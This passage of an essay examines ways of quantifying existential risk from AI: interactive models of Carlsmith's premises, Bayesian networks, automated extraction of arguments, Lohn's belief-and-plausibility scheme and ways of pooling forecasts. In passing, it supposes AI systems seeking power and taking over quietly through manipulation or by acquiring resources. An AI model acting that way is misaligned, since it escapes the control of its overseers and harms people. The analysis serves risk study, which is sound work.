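Some researchers have replaced Carlsmith's single product with models that let readers vary the inputs. The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built one in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also give weight to broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the tendency of new species to displace old ones. The model calculates the product of the six probabilities, an estimate based on the broader arguments, and a blend of the two.

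The model can also show the reviewers' disagreement. It fits a curve to the spread of their answers on each premise, draws a probability at random from each of the six curves, and multiplies the draws. After many repetitions, half of the products were below about 1% and a tenth were above about 15%.

The premises whose answers differ by the largest ratio contribute most to that spread. Among the four reviewers compared earlier, the highest answer was 800 times the lowest on premise 3 and 190 times the lowest on premise 5, but never more than 10 times the lowest on the other four premises. Whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe is one of those four, so more research on it would do little to narrow the spread.

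Froolow, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran a similar simulation and concluded that allowing for uncertainty about each premise makes the risk look lower. In the MTAIR model, the median result likewise drops from 5% to about 0.75% as users add uncertainty around Carlsmith's original figures. Knowing less about AI should not make it safer, and a smaller example shows why the median drops.

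Suppose a catastrophe requires two events, and we give each a 50% chance, so the product is 25%. Now suppose we are unsure about each probability, and think it equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely combinations, with products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median falls to 9%, but the mean is still 25%. The mean is the right estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because the one very dangerous case offsets the three safer ones.

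The effect also reverses if we estimate the chance of survival instead of catastrophe. If survival needs two things, each with either a 10% or a 90% chance, the median chance of survival falls to 9%, and uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. The mean again stays at 25%.

The median does indicate whether the risk will probably turn out to be low once we know more, which might be useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for research before acting. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used a simulation of this kind to study how many civilisations there are in our galaxy. The shift in the lower results mattered to them because they were asking how likely it was that the number was below one.

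Dependence between the premises changes the mean, but the MTAIR model treats the uncertainties about its six premises as independent. Its builders think they probably aren't.

### Networks of claims

A Bayesian network shows which claims depend on which. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of the claims it depends on being true or false, and software calculates the resulting probabilities. Someone who conditioned every estimate correctly could get the same answer by hand, but few people could keep track of all the estimates.

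One network, entered for an AI forecasting prize, links eleven claims. Its inputs for 2070 include a 65% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is affordable, a 65% chance that a workable design exists, and a 20% chance that the systems people connect it to are vulnerable enough for it to cause an existential catastrophe. The network gives a 1.7% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

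Working through the network's central figures by hand shows where the 1.7% comes from. The result is directly proportional to the 20% for vulnerability, an input the author recommended researching further, so using 40% would double it. The result also depends heavily on whether people can recognise a dangerous system before they use it. The risk is about 2.9% if they can't and about 0.2% if they can. The second figure is so low because the author assumed only a 1% chance of an incentive to build and use an AGI known to have the wrong goals and to be beyond control. A reader who expects companies to race ahead anyway might put that chance at 50%, which would raise the overall risk by about half.

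The main benefit of such models is that two people who disagree about the 1.7% can find the entry in the table that they disagree about. MTAIR's builders hope that a shared model can also help people reach agreement, and point to a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. After decades of deadlock, a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. But much of that dispute was about costs and effects that people could measure, and the parties had to choose from a short list of options. With AI, people also disagree about which boxes belong in the diagram. At a workshop on MTAIR's model, participants found that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural stage to include in stories where AI takes over quietly, through manipulation or by gaining resources legally.

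### Extracting networks automatically

Building these models by hand takes weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to build them. The system first lists a text's claims and identifies which claims support others. It then extracts the probabilities in a second pass, estimating them from the wording where the author gives no numbers.

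To see how well people do the same job, Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network from a paper on the risks of near-term AI. They worked separately for four to six hours each. They agreed almost completely on the structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. If an author writes that AI "may intensify" cyber warfare, one reader could reasonably put that at 40% and another at 70%.

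Meyer's system processed the same paper in under two minutes, but the thesis doesn't measure how accurate it was. Its discussion of accuracy is mostly about what a future test should find. Comparing the two human readers suggests that automatic extraction will be more useful for mapping what an argument depends on than for producing a risk estimate. If the original author never chose a number, the number in the network comes from the reader, whether a person or a language model.

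A precise output can look like a finding when it mostly follows from an assumption. In one example, Meyer supposes that a law requires safety certificates before companies deploy AI, and that this cuts the chance of someone deploying a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. The risk of catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Nearly all of that drop follows from the assumption that certificates would be 80–90% effective.

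### Separating support from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting three numbers instead. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The paper illustrates the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One sixth of the die definitely supports a star, two sixths count against it, and the other three sixths are unknown.

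For AI, the three numbers are the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. They add up to 1. Lohn calls the first number "belief". "Plausibility" is belief plus ignorance, which is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6 for the star. To get a probability, Lohn divides belief by the sum of the first two numbers, which gives 1/3 for the star.

Two experts who both put the risk of AI extinction at 25% could then mean very different things:

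| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

In Lohn's notation, the two experts' estimates are [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert has all the relevant information and thinks extinction fairly unlikely. The second has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker would probably want to pay for more research after hearing the second expert but not after hearing the first.

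Lohn suggests that some disagreements about AI may arise because people see the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe but differ over how much evidence there is against it. This could be true of the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. Nobody asked them, but their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it.

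### Combining the experts' numbers

Lohn combines experts' estimates with rules from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed as an alternative to ordinary probability. If one expert says [0.15, 0.85, 0] and another says [0.2, 0.8, 0], multiplying the numbers on which they agree gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

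Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and interpreted them differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each number across the experts and rescales the results.

| Rule | For | Against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Yager's | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |

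Dempster's rule can combine expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4% because it treats each expert as having started at 50% and found evidence that lowered the number. Together, the two experts then have more reason for optimism than either has alone. But 50% is a strange starting point for the probability of human extinction. If both experts had started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of 81%. The same two estimates can therefore combine to 4%, 17% or 81%, depending on where the experts started and how much their evidence overlaps.

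The analyst also has to decide whether an expert's leftover probability is ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% are treated as ignorance, combining their estimates gives 0.32 for catastrophe and nothing against it. Lohn also allows analysts to discount experts they consider unreliable, though someone has to choose the reliability figure. At 30% reliability, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], where the last number is ignorance.

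Lohn admits that having several rules that can give such varied results is an important shortcoming, and that some of the rules lead to paradoxes. In the best-known paradox, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour becomes certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

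### Whether decisions need a probability

Many people who advise governments want more use of probabilities. CNAS, a Washington research group, argued in 2017 that forecasts for policymakers must be numerically precise and probabilistic, and that officials should work out how good or bad each outcome would be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends pooling many people's forecasts to quantify the intelligence agencies' uncertainty, so that decision-makers can allocate resources.

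Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a measure that would prevent $100 billion of damage from an AI accident. If money is all that matters, the measure is worth buying when the accident is more than 10% likely. Expert 2's numbers don't settle whether to buy it, because 10% lies between the evidence for (0.1%) and the plausibility (99.7%). A government that acted only on the evidence for would not buy the measure, but one that acted on plausibility would buy it, along with protection against almost anything else that nobody understands, including disasters that might follow from *not* developing AI.

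To choose, the government has to decide how to treat the ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out and gives 25%, while splitting it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50%. The formula is also unreliable at the extremes. If an expert assigned 0.001 to catastrophe, 0 to no catastrophe and 0.999 to ignorance, it would give a probability of 100%.

Another objection is that nobody could tell whether the new numbers were accurate. In a National Academies publication, the psychologist Barbara Mellers doubts that intelligence agencies can judge new analytic tools without a numerical measure of accuracy. Forecasts of 25% can be scored over many cases, but it is unclear what would show that a plausibility of 99.7% was wrong. Lohn replies that the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than accuracy.

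Ordinary probability can also express much of what Lohn wants, by showing how far an estimate would move with new evidence. Suppose one person says 25% after seeing one success in four trials, and another says it after seeing 250 in 1,000. If the next trial succeeds, the first person's success rate rises to 40%, while the second's stays at about 25%. An expert could report a probability for AI catastrophe and how much it would change after an event such as a serious accident, much as McCaslin and colleagues asked their forecasters to do.

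These objections count against replacing probabilities, but Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Asking them takes little effort and would probably be useful even if nobody used the combination rules, which are the weakest part of the proposal.

### Adding forecasts to the older techniques

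Mandel and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner in which US intelligence analysts' forecasts on a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions from conventional analysis. Yet *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) found that the intelligence agencies had struggled to build such forecasts into their reports. After interviewing current and former officials, Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that the agencies state likelihoods as percentages, pool forecasts without running a market, and write forecasting into their guidelines for analysis.

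RAND's proposal is meant to be easier to adopt. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that agencies should add forecasting to the structured techniques they already use, such as scenario planning and red team analysis. Analysts would keep these methods but define questions more carefully and attach probabilities to their judgments.

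*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a related method from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus. A team writes several scenarios and identifies the forces behind each one and the signs that it is under way. The team turns those signs into questions with clear answers and deadlines, then keeps the questions whose answers it would learn the most from. Forecasters assign probabilities, and the team revises the scenarios as the forecasts change or when an answer contradicts an important assumption.

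Scenarios and forecasting questions could make up for each other's weaknesses. Scenarios alone don't show which future is more likely, and forecasting questions are often too narrow to be useful on their own. Starting with scenarios is risky, because the experts in Tetlock's exercises gave them too much total probability after exploring them in detail. Coherentization could correct that if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping, but scenarios about AI seldom do.

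For Carlsmith's fourth premise, a team might forecast whether unintended power-seeking by AI systems will cause more than $1 billion of losses by the end of 2028. Others could score the forecasts in 2029. The team would still have to judge how much such losses should raise the probability of a trillion dollars of damage, but writing that judgment down in advance would make the result harder to explain away.
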